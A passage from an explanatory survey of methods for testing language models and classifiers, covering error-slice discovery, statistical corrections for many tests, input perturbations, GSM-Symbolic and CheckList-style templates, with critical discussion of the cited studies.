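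Spotlight and Domino, both from 2022, look for failures among these points. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, describe Spotlight as a search for regions where the points are dense and the model's loss is high. Domino takes an embedding of each example, the correct label and the model's prediction, and fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as overlapping clusters and estimates the centre and spread of each. Because labels and predictions help to determine the clusters, examples tend to be grouped together if they have similar content and the model gets them wrong in the same way. Domino then describes each group with a phrase whose embedding lies close to it. This step works for photographs because Domino uses CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space.

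These groups often match a real weakness only partly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, ran several methods on a benchmark whose weak slices are known. They took the ten examples that each method ranked highest in a group and counted how many belonged to the real weak slice. Depending on the type of weakness, the share was 36–53% for Domino, 29–43% for Spotlight and 47–61% for their own method, which explicitly rewards groups whose members lie close together. Real weaknesses that the benchmark's makers hadn't labelled don't count, so the methods may be somewhat better than these figures imply.

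Konforti and colleagues also object that Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which played no part in the model's decision. A phrase like "dogs in snow" may fit the photographs even when the model fails because of the lighting.

### Applying the idea to language models

Most of this work concerns images or simple labels. A language model can produce many acceptable outputs, so there is often no single error to group. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same text and looking for kinds of words that one predicts better than the other.

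The method uses about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. For each word, it combines the probabilities that the two models gave the word with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that reflects the word and its context. It scales up the probabilities so that the other numbers don't outweigh them. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each list of 770 numbers using only a few of its 3,000 features. One feature might respond to "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another to exclamation marks after emotional statements.

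For each feature, the program collects up to 50 words that trigger it most strongly. It keeps the feature only if the two models' probabilities on those words typically differ by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes and checks a label for each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

Tjuatja and Neubig compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The larger models were better at archaic spelling and vernacular. The chat versions were better on certain kinds of dialogue but worse at predicting text in general. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 9.9 for the original. With the same method, they also found differences in formatting and sentence structure between models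 with nearly identical perplexity.

These findings are suggestive, but Tjuatja and Neubig rely mostly on reading the groups and judging whether they make sense. The probabilities help shape the features, and the program then keeps the features with large differences in probability, so the selection may account for some of the difference. Before relying on the "if you were" finding, a tester should compare the two models on such phrases from new text. A model that predicts words better also may not give better answers.

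In another approach, a person helps during the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, begin with an example in which GPT-5, asked for a one-word answer on whether London or Montreal is further north, wrongly answered "Montreal". The model may assume that colder cities are further north. A program could then propose a related case, such as whether a traveller from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, to which GPT-5 wrongly answered "South". A person confirms that the two errors belong together, and the program uses this answer to choose the next case.

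Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler problem. They took online comments that people had already sorted into groups and measured how many labels a program needed to recognise a group from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Labelling the comments the program was least sure of worked better than labelling random ones. Groups defined by topic, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels. Groups defined by reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder. The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy, with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels.

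That figure is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report how well a trivial rule would do. If only 15% of the comments belonged to the group, a program that labelled every comment as outside it would be 85% accurate. They also report the highest accuracy each method reached on the test data, which overstates how well all of them perform. And since the groups existed in advance, the experiment tests how little effort it takes for a program to recognise a known group. It doesn't show that the method would have found the north–south problem without the first example.

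### Weak slices that appear by chance

The more slices a program examines, the more will look weak by chance. With 172 slices, as in the Salesforce case study, testing each at the 5% level flags 172 × 0.05 = 8.6 on average even if none is weak. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁷², which is above 99.9%. Even with eight tests it is 34%. Real slices usually overlap, since a long review of a kettle belongs to both the "long" and the "kettle" slice. Overlap leaves the average at 8.6, but false alarms then tend to occur together, so several related ones can look like independent evidence of a weakness.

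The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 172 slices, each would need a p-value below 0.0003 to be flagged as weak. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the slice is no weaker than the rest. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real weaknesses.

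The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows a few false alarms as long as they make up a small share of the report. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value in place r with r × q / m, where m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false alarms. With q at 10% and 172 tests, the limit is about 0.0006 for the smallest p-value and 0.006 for the tenth. The tester finds the last p-value within its limit and reports the corresponding slice and all those before it. If the tests are independent, false alarms will make up at most 10% of the report on average.

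Both corrections require the number of tests to be known beforehand, but Slice Finder's search has no predetermined length. Chung and colleagues instead use alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of a budget and each significant result adds to it. Slice Finder stakes the whole budget on every test, on the assumption that the large slices it checks first are the most likely to be real finds. An early test without a significant result can therefore leave little or no budget for later slices.

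A tester can also hold back half the data, search for weak slices in the other half, and report only those that look weak in both. The held-out half also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, because the worst of 172 slices probably owes some of its bad score to luck that is unlikely to repeat. But each half has fewer examples, and the invented shop would have about twenty negated reviews in each.

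### Decoys

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) combine a held-out half of the data with another way to estimate how large a difference in error rates chance can produce. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "this question is long". For each property, it subtracts the error rate of the examples without it from the error rate of those with it. It then makes decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the examples. A decoy keeps the same number of each label, but the labels no longer depend on what the examples contain, so any difference in error rates is due to chance.

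JANUS next looks for a threshold that many real properties pass and few decoys do. At each possible threshold it estimates the share of false finds:

estimated false share = (L / K) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys pass. The estimate is then (10/200) × 10/6, or about 8%, which is within the 10% limit that Repantis and colleagues set. The properties that pass are then tested on the held-out half, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

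They tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 160 questions that asked it to find a code in a set of linked tables. It got 102 right. Its error rate was 65% on questions that needed a chain of three lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed this property and five more, four of which were combinations that included the long chain. The difference for long chains shrank from 67 points in the first half of the questions to 48 in the second, while for one of the combinations it grew from 27 to 42, so differences measured on 80 questions are rough.

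JANUS confirmed no weak slices on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, although SliceLine, a program that searches for slices with high error rates, returned some. SliceLine's slices could have been due to chance, or JANUS could have missed real ones. To investigate, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same size and planted one real weakness of 15 points in each. JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of the runs. For JANUS to catch the weakness 80% of the time, it had to be about 36 points in two of the audits and 46 in the third. With samples like these, failing to confirm any weak slices is almost no evidence that a model has none.

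The decoys added little. Benjamini–Hochberg, with the same 10% setting and held-out check, confirmed the same six properties. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, JANUS confirmed at least one finding in 3–9% of the runs and Benjamini–Hochberg in about 1.5%. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut JANUS's rate on the LongBench data from 8.4% to 3.7%. For most testers, Benjamini–Hochberg with a held-out half is simpler and, on this evidence, safer.

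### Do the groups help people?

After a program groups errors by meaning, a person still has to look at each group and say what its members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. The study used photographs and an object-detection model, so the results may not carry over to text, but every method that shows people a sample of errors depends on the same step.

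Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. Domino had produced some of the groups and PlaneSpot, a similar method, had produced others. The rest were random samples of the model's mistakes. The students didn't know which was which. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that matched their description.

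To check the 180 descriptions, the researchers used CLIP and their own judgement to find photographs that matched each one, then measured the model's accuracy on those photographs. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's accuracy for that kind of object. They couldn't find 15 matching photographs for 44 descriptions, so 136 remained.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
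|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over randomly chosen mistakes could be due to chance. Even with Domino, about one description in four was wrong, and a company that acted on a wrong description would collect new data to fix a problem that didn't exist.

People also couldn't judge whether a description was correct by how well it fitted the photographs. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

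Johnson and colleagues think the fit misleads people because the programs look for errors. A program can pick out the failures within a category and leave out the successes, so the category looks worse than it is. For example, suppose 12 of the 50 reviews that the invented shop's classifier got wrong mention a battery. Someone who read only those 50 might conclude that the classifier can't handle battery complaints. But if 240 of all 1,000 reviews mention a battery, the classifier got 228 of them right, which is 95%, the same as its overall accuracy.

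The remedy is to use the description to filter data that was not used in the search, and to count the right answers as well as the wrong ones. Several of the students asked for something like this, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also show users examples that contradict their idea, since people tend to look for evidence that supports it.

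## Transforming inputs and checking the response

A tester can transform an example by changing one thing about it, such as its capitalization, and compare the outputs before and after. Slicing instead compares different examples.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it on programs whose correct output is hard to know in advance, because the tester needs only a rule for how two outputs should relate. For example, a tester may not know the length of the shortest route from Lisbon to Warsaw, but an extra stop can't make it shorter. If a route planner returns a shorter route after the tester adds a stop, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

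For the invented review classifier, let x be a review and T an edit. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives, and s(x) its score from 0 to 1 for how likely the review is to be positive. An invariance test uses an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error, and expects

f(T(x)) = f(x)

A directional test uses an edit that should push the output one way. If the edit adds a complaint, the score shouldn't rise:

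s(T(x)) ≤ s(x) + ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, because tiny changes in the score mean little. Suppose the classifier scores "The kettle boils fast" at 0.92, and the shop adds "The lid broke after a week." With a tolerance of 0.02, a new score of 0.60 passes and a new score of 0.96 fails. The label is "positive" in both cases, so a test that compared only labels would miss the failure.

Neither test needs labels, so the shop could run them on 100,000 reviews from its website instead of the 1,000 labelled by hand. But a pass doesn't mean the answers are right, since a classifier that gives every review the label "positive" and the same score always passes both tests. If the shop has labels and the edit preserves them, it can reuse them for the edited reviews and calculate the drop in accuracy.

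Some edits change the right answer in a way the tester can work out. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of These", which then became the correct option. They also changed an instruction to give exactly two answers so that it asked for four, and adjusted the program that checks the result. A lower score after such an edit doesn't always mean the model is brittle. Noticing that none of the options fits may be harder than recognising the right one.

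### Kinds of edit and what they imitate

These invented reviews show the main families:

| Edit | Before → after | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | The lid won't close. → The lid wom't clsoe. | Someone typing quickly on a phone |
| Spacing | The lid won't close. → The lidwon't cl ose. | Text from a scan or a badly copied document |
| Synonyms | A quick, quiet kettle. → A fast, silent kettle. | Customers with different vocabularies |
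| Paraphrase | It stopped working after a week. → A week later it was dead. | Customers who phrase things differently |
| Names and numbers | Anna's kettle lasted 3 days. → Priya's kettle lasted 4 days. | New people, products and quantities |
| Dialect | It doesn't work any more. → It don't work no more. | Customers who don't write standard English |
| Translation there and back | I would not buy it again. → I wouldn't purchase it once more. | Reviews that a program has translated |
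| Irrelevant text | Great kettle. → I ordered it on a Tuesday. Great kettle. | Customers who add asides |
| Layout | Great kettle, boils fast. → GREAT KETTLE - boils fast | Text pasted from a list or form |

The 2021 paper that introduced NL-Augmenter, a collection built by many contributors, described 117 transformations and 23 filters for picking out slices. Tran describes the collection as task-sensitive, which matters because the same edit can preserve the correct answer in one task and change it in another. Replacing "France" with "Spain" rarely changes whether a review is positive, but it changes the answer to "What is the capital of France?"

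According to Tran, such small edits affect language models because the models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A misspelling can break a familiar word into pieces that rarely occur together. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Tran's examples one swap of easily confused words turned a right answer into a wrong one without changing the number of tokens.

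Testers measure the amount of change in different units. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each character a fixed chance of being wrong, whereas Kodavali and Singh altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. A 5% chance per character puts at least one error into about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵), so "5% typos" can be closer to Kodavali and Singh's middle setting than to their lowest. Brittlebench defaults to a 50% chance of an error in each word. Few customers misspell half their words, so accuracy at that level is more useful as a stress test than as an estimate of everyday performance.

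The realism of a typing-error test also depends on which characters replace the original letters. Chan and colleagues compared random characters with letters from neighbouring keys on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They measured how much the generated text differed from the original output, with 0 meaning identical. At a 30% replacement rate, the difference was 0.88 for random characters and 0.80 for neighbouring keys. Using random characters to imitate typing errors therefore somewhat overstates the damage, at least on a model like GPT-2.

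Dialect is harder to imitate than typing errors. A rule that turns every "doesn't" into "don't" may produce sentences that no speaker of the dialect would write, so the shop would do better to ask speakers to rewrite some reviews. Translating a review into another language and back may tidy up the text and make it easier to classify.

### When an edit changes the right answer

An invariance test is valid only if the edit preserves the label. Programs that substitute synonyms often look words up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, but many words have several meanings, and the program can pick a synonym for the wrong one. "A cool gadget" can become "a cold gadget", and "a cheap kettle", written by a customer pleased with the price, can become "a shoddy kettle".

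Deleting words is riskier still. Some programs remove stopwords, which are short, common words that carry little meaning on their own, and many stopword lists include "not". Deleting it from "not bad at all" reverses the meaning of a review. Deleting "to" can change the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a $50 kettle "fell to $20", it costs $20, but if it "fell $20", it costs $30.

Typing errors added by a program can also change meaning by accident. Kodavali and Singh give the example of a question about the fallacy that "happens when someone concludes" something. In the misspelt version, the program replaced "when" with "which", a correctly spelt word that makes the sentence ungrammatical. This is more than a typo, though a reader can probably still work out the question.

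A few invalid edits can spoil a test, because a good model is most likely to change its answer when the meaning has changed. Suppose the shop swaps synonyms in 1,000 reviews and accidentally reverses the sentiment of 20. The classifier rightly changes its answer on those 20 and wrongly changes it on 30 others. The test counts 50 failures, and 40% of them come from invalid edits, although only 2% of the edits were invalid. If the classifier had made only five real errors, invalid edits would account for 20 of the 25 failures, or 80%, so the edits need more careful checking when the model is better.

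### Rules, people and models as checkers

Rule-based checks take the least effort. A program that transforms inputs can leave negations and numbers unchanged, or skip words with several common meanings. Romanou and colleagues, for example, kept the typing errors they introduced out of equations. A rule can also limit the edit distance, the number of letters that change, but this is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" is a small edit that can reverse the meaning, and a good paraphrase may change most of the letters.

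Comparing embeddings is a more direct way to check whether meaning is preserved. Romanou and colleagues measured the embedding similarity between their original and edited questions, excluding paraphrases, and found an average of 0.962 out of a maximum of 1. This suggests that the edits kept the general subject of the questions, but two sentences that differ by one "not" can also have very similar embeddings. An average over thousands of pairs would also hardly change if a few edits had reversed a question's meaning.

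People can judge whether an edit has changed the correct answer, but their time is expensive. A language model can judge far more edits, and testers can measure how often it agrees with people. Romanou and colleagues used both kinds of judge, and counted an edit as valid if the correct answer stayed the same and the edit removed nothing needed to reach it. They checked the four riskiest edits (typing errors, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words) on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each combination of edit and benchmark, three experts labelled 35 pairs of original and edited questions (840 in all), and GPT-5 judged 100 pairs (2,400 in all).

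In GPT-5's check, five of the 2,400 edited questions (0.2%) had lost crucial information. The failures came from edits like splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" or "to" between two quantities. All five involved two benchmarks and two kinds of edit, so at least one combination of benchmark and edit had two or more failures in its 100 questions.

The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5's judgments, and the experts seem to have been stricter. Two people who each reject one pair in 500 will agree at least 99.6% of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 89% of the time and with GPT-5 94% of the time. If these figures are for the yes/no question of whether an edit lost crucial information, the average expert must have rejected at least 5% of the pairs. Invalid edits at that rate could explain a noticeable part of an accuracy drop of several points.

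The method may also have made the edits look safer than they are, because both the experts and GPT-5 saw the original question next to the edited one, which makes damaged text easier to interpret. A harder check would show people only the edited question and ask them to answer it. The paper's main text says GPT-5 judged every kind of edit, but the appendix describes it judging only the riskiest four, which fits the total of 2,400.

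The check also left out the two benchmarks where models write an answer instead of choosing one. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, models copied split words into their code and produced lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. Romanou and colleagues count this as brittleness, which is debatable, because the exact spelling of a name is part of a coding task and a model that copies the name as given is arguably following instructions.

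The researchers checked the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, separately. Three experts rated them, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers had included some deliberately poor paraphrases to test the raters. GPT-4o also rated the paraphrases, and its score matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time. But matches are likely when nearly every score is a 4 or 5, and GPT-4o's ranking of the paraphrases agreed only moderately with the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.45). A model that rates its own paraphrases may also miss errors for the same reasons it made them.

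The shop could combine these checks by using rules to block obvious mistakes, a model to screen the remaining edits, and a person to read a random sample plus every pair on which the classifier changed its answer. In the example above, finding the 20 false alarms would mean reading 50 pairs instead of 1,000. The random sample is still necessary because an edit may reverse a review's meaning without the classifier changing its answer, and the invariance test would count that miss as a pass.

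### GSM-Symbolic

Testers can also rewrite a whole benchmark. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school math word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers.

One problem concerns a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and asks for the price of 60 minutes. Written as a template, with prices a and b, a change of price after m minutes and a call of n minutes, the answer is

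a × m + b × (n − m)

With the original numbers, that is 0.60 × 10 + 0.50 × 50, or $31. A program can choose new numbers and calculate the new answer, so nobody has to label the 5,000 versions by hand. Templates also need conditions, such as that the number of children must divide evenly into groups. Mirzadeh and colleagues confirmed that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and they read ten versions of each template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

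A second set, GSM-NoOp, adds clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini, then one of OpenAI's newest models, and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. These are some of the results, as percentages:

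| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on questions with new names and numbers than on the originals. New names alone made less difference than new numbers. Some of the figures for small models look like copying errors. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, but the paper lists the same score for both on the new ones, 25.6 ± 3.25.

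Adding irrelevant clauses hurt performance far more. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model can reason and still assume, as pupils often do, that every number in a maths problem is relevant. Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the condition matters. Without people's scores on the same questions, it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects a weakness that only models have.

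### Statistical objections

The smaller drops, from new names and numbers, led to a dispute about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the 5,000 new questions into 50 sets of 100 and compared the 50 scores with the model's score on the original questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the new scores averaged 82.1% with a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.38 / √50, or 0.48 points. The original score of 88% is more than 12 standard errors above that average, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a drop.

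But this treats the 88% as exact, when it comes from only 100 questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts case study of the basic statistics in a recent paper, argues for more rigour in such comparisons and, according to Mirzadeh and colleagues, for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. The standard error of the original score is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.2 points. Adding the much smaller uncertainty of the new score brings the standard error of the difference to 3.3 points. The drop of 5.9 points is then only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the assumptions behind this test, but accept that their drops aren't significant under them.

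They also pointed out that scores varied among the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance can produce gaps that large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The variation does confirm a real inconsistency, since these models got some versions of a question right and others wrong, but the average score already implied errors of this kind.

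Comparing the two scores as if they came from unrelated questions is too cautious, since each new question has an original with the same structure. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used a method that takes this pairing into account. If p is the probability that a model answers correctly, their equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + b × new + d

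Here "new" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and d adjusts for how easy each template is. If b is reliably below zero, the model does worse on new versions of the same questions. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates to see how reliable b was.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, without correction for testing 20 models. Chance alone would produce only about one such result, so the effect is probably real for several models, but it is much less general than Mirzadeh and colleagues claimed. The other 12 models may still have a small drop, since 100 original questions are too few to detect one reliably.

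Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question, which gives log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, for the kiwi problem. After they controlled for this measure, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers were still too small for arithmetic to matter, and had shown that two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But school problems involve more than addition, and small models may be worse at arithmetic in the middle of a longer solution.

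The causes also seem to vary from model to model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities first, which suggests it was losing track of them. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. These explanations are guesses based on the models' behaviour, since nobody examined their internals.

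These objections don't affect the results for irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues didn't test. GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is far too large to be due to chance. But GPT-4o is from 2024, and neither study includes newer models. The version with new names and numbers wouldn't separate strong models well, because GPT-4o and o1-mini already scored about 95% on it. Researchers have since built other variants of GSM8K, including GSM-Ranges, which uses larger numbers, and GSM-Identity, which rewrites problems into equivalent ones.

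### Finding memorized questions

Rewriting a benchmark also helps show whether a model has memorized it. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may be in the training data of later models. A model that has memorized the answer "$31" will get the original phone question right without calculating, but if the call lasts 70 minutes instead of 60, the correct answer is $36. A model that scores much higher on the originals than on new versions of equal difficulty may therefore have been trained on the originals.

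To detect memorized answers, the new versions of a question have to change the answer. If the tester changes only the names, a memorized answer is still correct. This makes one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' findings ambiguous. When only the names changed, scores stayed close to the originals, which could be because the models can handle unfamiliar names or because they had memorized the answers.

Memorization, larger numbers, invalid edits and chance can all cause a gap between old and new versions. The wrong answers are more informative than the gap. If a model answers "$31" to the 70-minute question, and repeats the original answers to many other altered questions, it is probably recalling the originals. A range of unrelated wrong answers suggests ordinary mistakes. Testers can also compare the model with one that can't have seen the questions because its training ended before the benchmark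 came out.

Changing the numbers in a question doesn't detect every kind of memorization, because a model that has memorized the steps of a solution, and not just its answer, can apply them to any version of the template. GSM1K avoids this problem by using entirely new questions in the style of GSM8K. These may be easier or harder than the old ones, though, whereas a template keeps the structure the same.

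Rewritten questions can also leak into training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and all the questions they generated, so later models may have trained on them. Anyone who uses the templates now should at least generate new numbers, and a reliable check on memorization requires some unpublished templates.

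## Writing new test cases

Slices and edits both start from existing data, so they are little use for testing behaviour that rarely appears in that data. Forty of the invented shop's 1,000 reviews contain a negation, and perhaps two of those take the form "I thought it would be useless, but it wasn't". A tester could write fifty more of these in an hour, while customers might take months to send that many.

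Existing data may also fail to isolate the behaviour. Someone who writes "I didn't like it, the lid broke and it leaks" has made two complaints besides the negation, so a classifier that ignores "didn't" can still get the label right. Ribeiro and colleagues found signs of this in BERT and in RoBERTa, a similar model. Trained on SST-2, a benchmark of film reviews, the models scored 91.5% and 93.9% respectively on its validation examples that contain a negation. But on simple invented sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT was wrong 85% of the time and RoBERTa 7%.

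### The CheckList grid

Software engineers test a program piece by piece, on small inputs with known outputs. A language model has no separate piece that handles, for example, negation, so Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList organizes tests by ability. The tester draws a grid with abilities as rows and kinds of test as columns, and should add rows for their own task to the suggested ones. The suggested rows are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, typing errors and other noise, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic.

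One column is for minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple labelled cases that isolate one ability. The other two are for the invariance and directional tests described in the previous section. The tester tries to think of a test for each empty cell, although some cells have no sensible test and stay empty.

### From a template to a failure rate

Suppose the invented shop wants to know whether its classifier recognises a complaint that consists of a negated compliment. A tester writes a template with three gaps:

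I {negation} {verb} this {product}.

The word lists are "don't", "didn't", "no longer" and "can't say I" for the negation, "like", "enjoy" and "trust" for the verb, and five products. A program fills the gaps in every combination, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 sentences. Every one of them should come out as negative. The invented results are:

| Negation | Example | Wrong, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| don't | I don't trust this kettle. | 0 |
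| didn't | I didn't like this lamp. | 0 |
| no longer | I no longer enjoy this radio. | 9 |
| can't say I | I can't say I like this toaster. | 15 |

The failure rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of cases, here 24 / 60, or 40%. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because the total depends on the word lists. If the tester had not thought of "can't say I", the rate would have been 9 / 45, or 20%. The sixty cases also aren't independent. Ten more products would triple the number of sentences and make the rate look more precise, but the shop would learn almost nothing new about negation.

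A classifier that answers "negative" to every short sentence would pass this test. The tester therefore also needs a test where the right answer is positive, such as "I really like this kettle".

CheckList's software fills in templates and uses RoBERTa to suggest words for the gaps. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists. The tester checks labels once per word list instead of once per sentence. This saves a lot of work, but if the tester puts "regret" in the positive list by mistake, every sentence that uses it gets the wrong label.

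### Failures in commercial and research models

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold, along with BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I despised that aircraft. | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
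| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The two research models were trained only on film reviews, yet they beat the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require a "neutral" answer. Ribeiro and colleagues selected tests with high failure rates for the table, so it overstates how often the services failed on CheckList tests in general.

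A rate of 100% usually means that the model treats every sentence from a template alike, so it is closer to one observation than to hundreds. It is also risky to read a rate as a measure of the whole ability. For example, the row for the order of events includes two tests on a task where the model decides whether two questions mean the same. RoBERTa always distinguished "before becoming an agent" from "after becoming an agent", but failed to distinguish "is an advisor" from "used to be an advisor" 96.8% of the time.

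Templates are most useful when the tester changes a single word. Ribeiro and colleagues took a version of BERT trained on SQuAD, gave it sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", and asked it who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to contain enough matching pairs to reveal this.

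The obvious objection is that nobody writes sentences like the one about the Tuesday pilot. *AEON* (2022) makes a related complaint about automatically generated tests, which can be unnatural enough to cause false alarms and are then unlikely to help anyone improve the software. A defender of CheckList can reply that people understand the odd sentences without trouble, so a model that really handled negation should too. That is a fair defence of the test as a diagnosis, but it doesn't turn the failure rate into a forecast. The errors that a weakness causes in use are roughly

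share of inputs with the feature × failure rate on real inputs with the feature

and a template supplies neither number. If one review in 500 ends with a negation like "but it wasn't", a classifier that gets all of them wrong loses 0.2 points of accuracy.

### Does the grid help testers?

Ribeiro, who worked at Microsoft, and his colleagues tried CheckList with the team behind the company's sentiment service, which already had its own test sets for problems such as negation. In about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, with the researchers' help. The team found "many previously unknown bugs", but the researchers don't say how many there were or how big the team was.

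The other study is better evidence. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, six in each of three groups, spent two hours testing BERT on the task of spotting duplicate questions. These are the averages per person:

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
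| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both the list and the templates wrote more than twice as many tests as those without guidance and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the extra bugs came from using the list, which is less than a page long. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases, but bugs found per person rose only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance with six people per group. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, and someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical totals.

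### Small edits that change the answer

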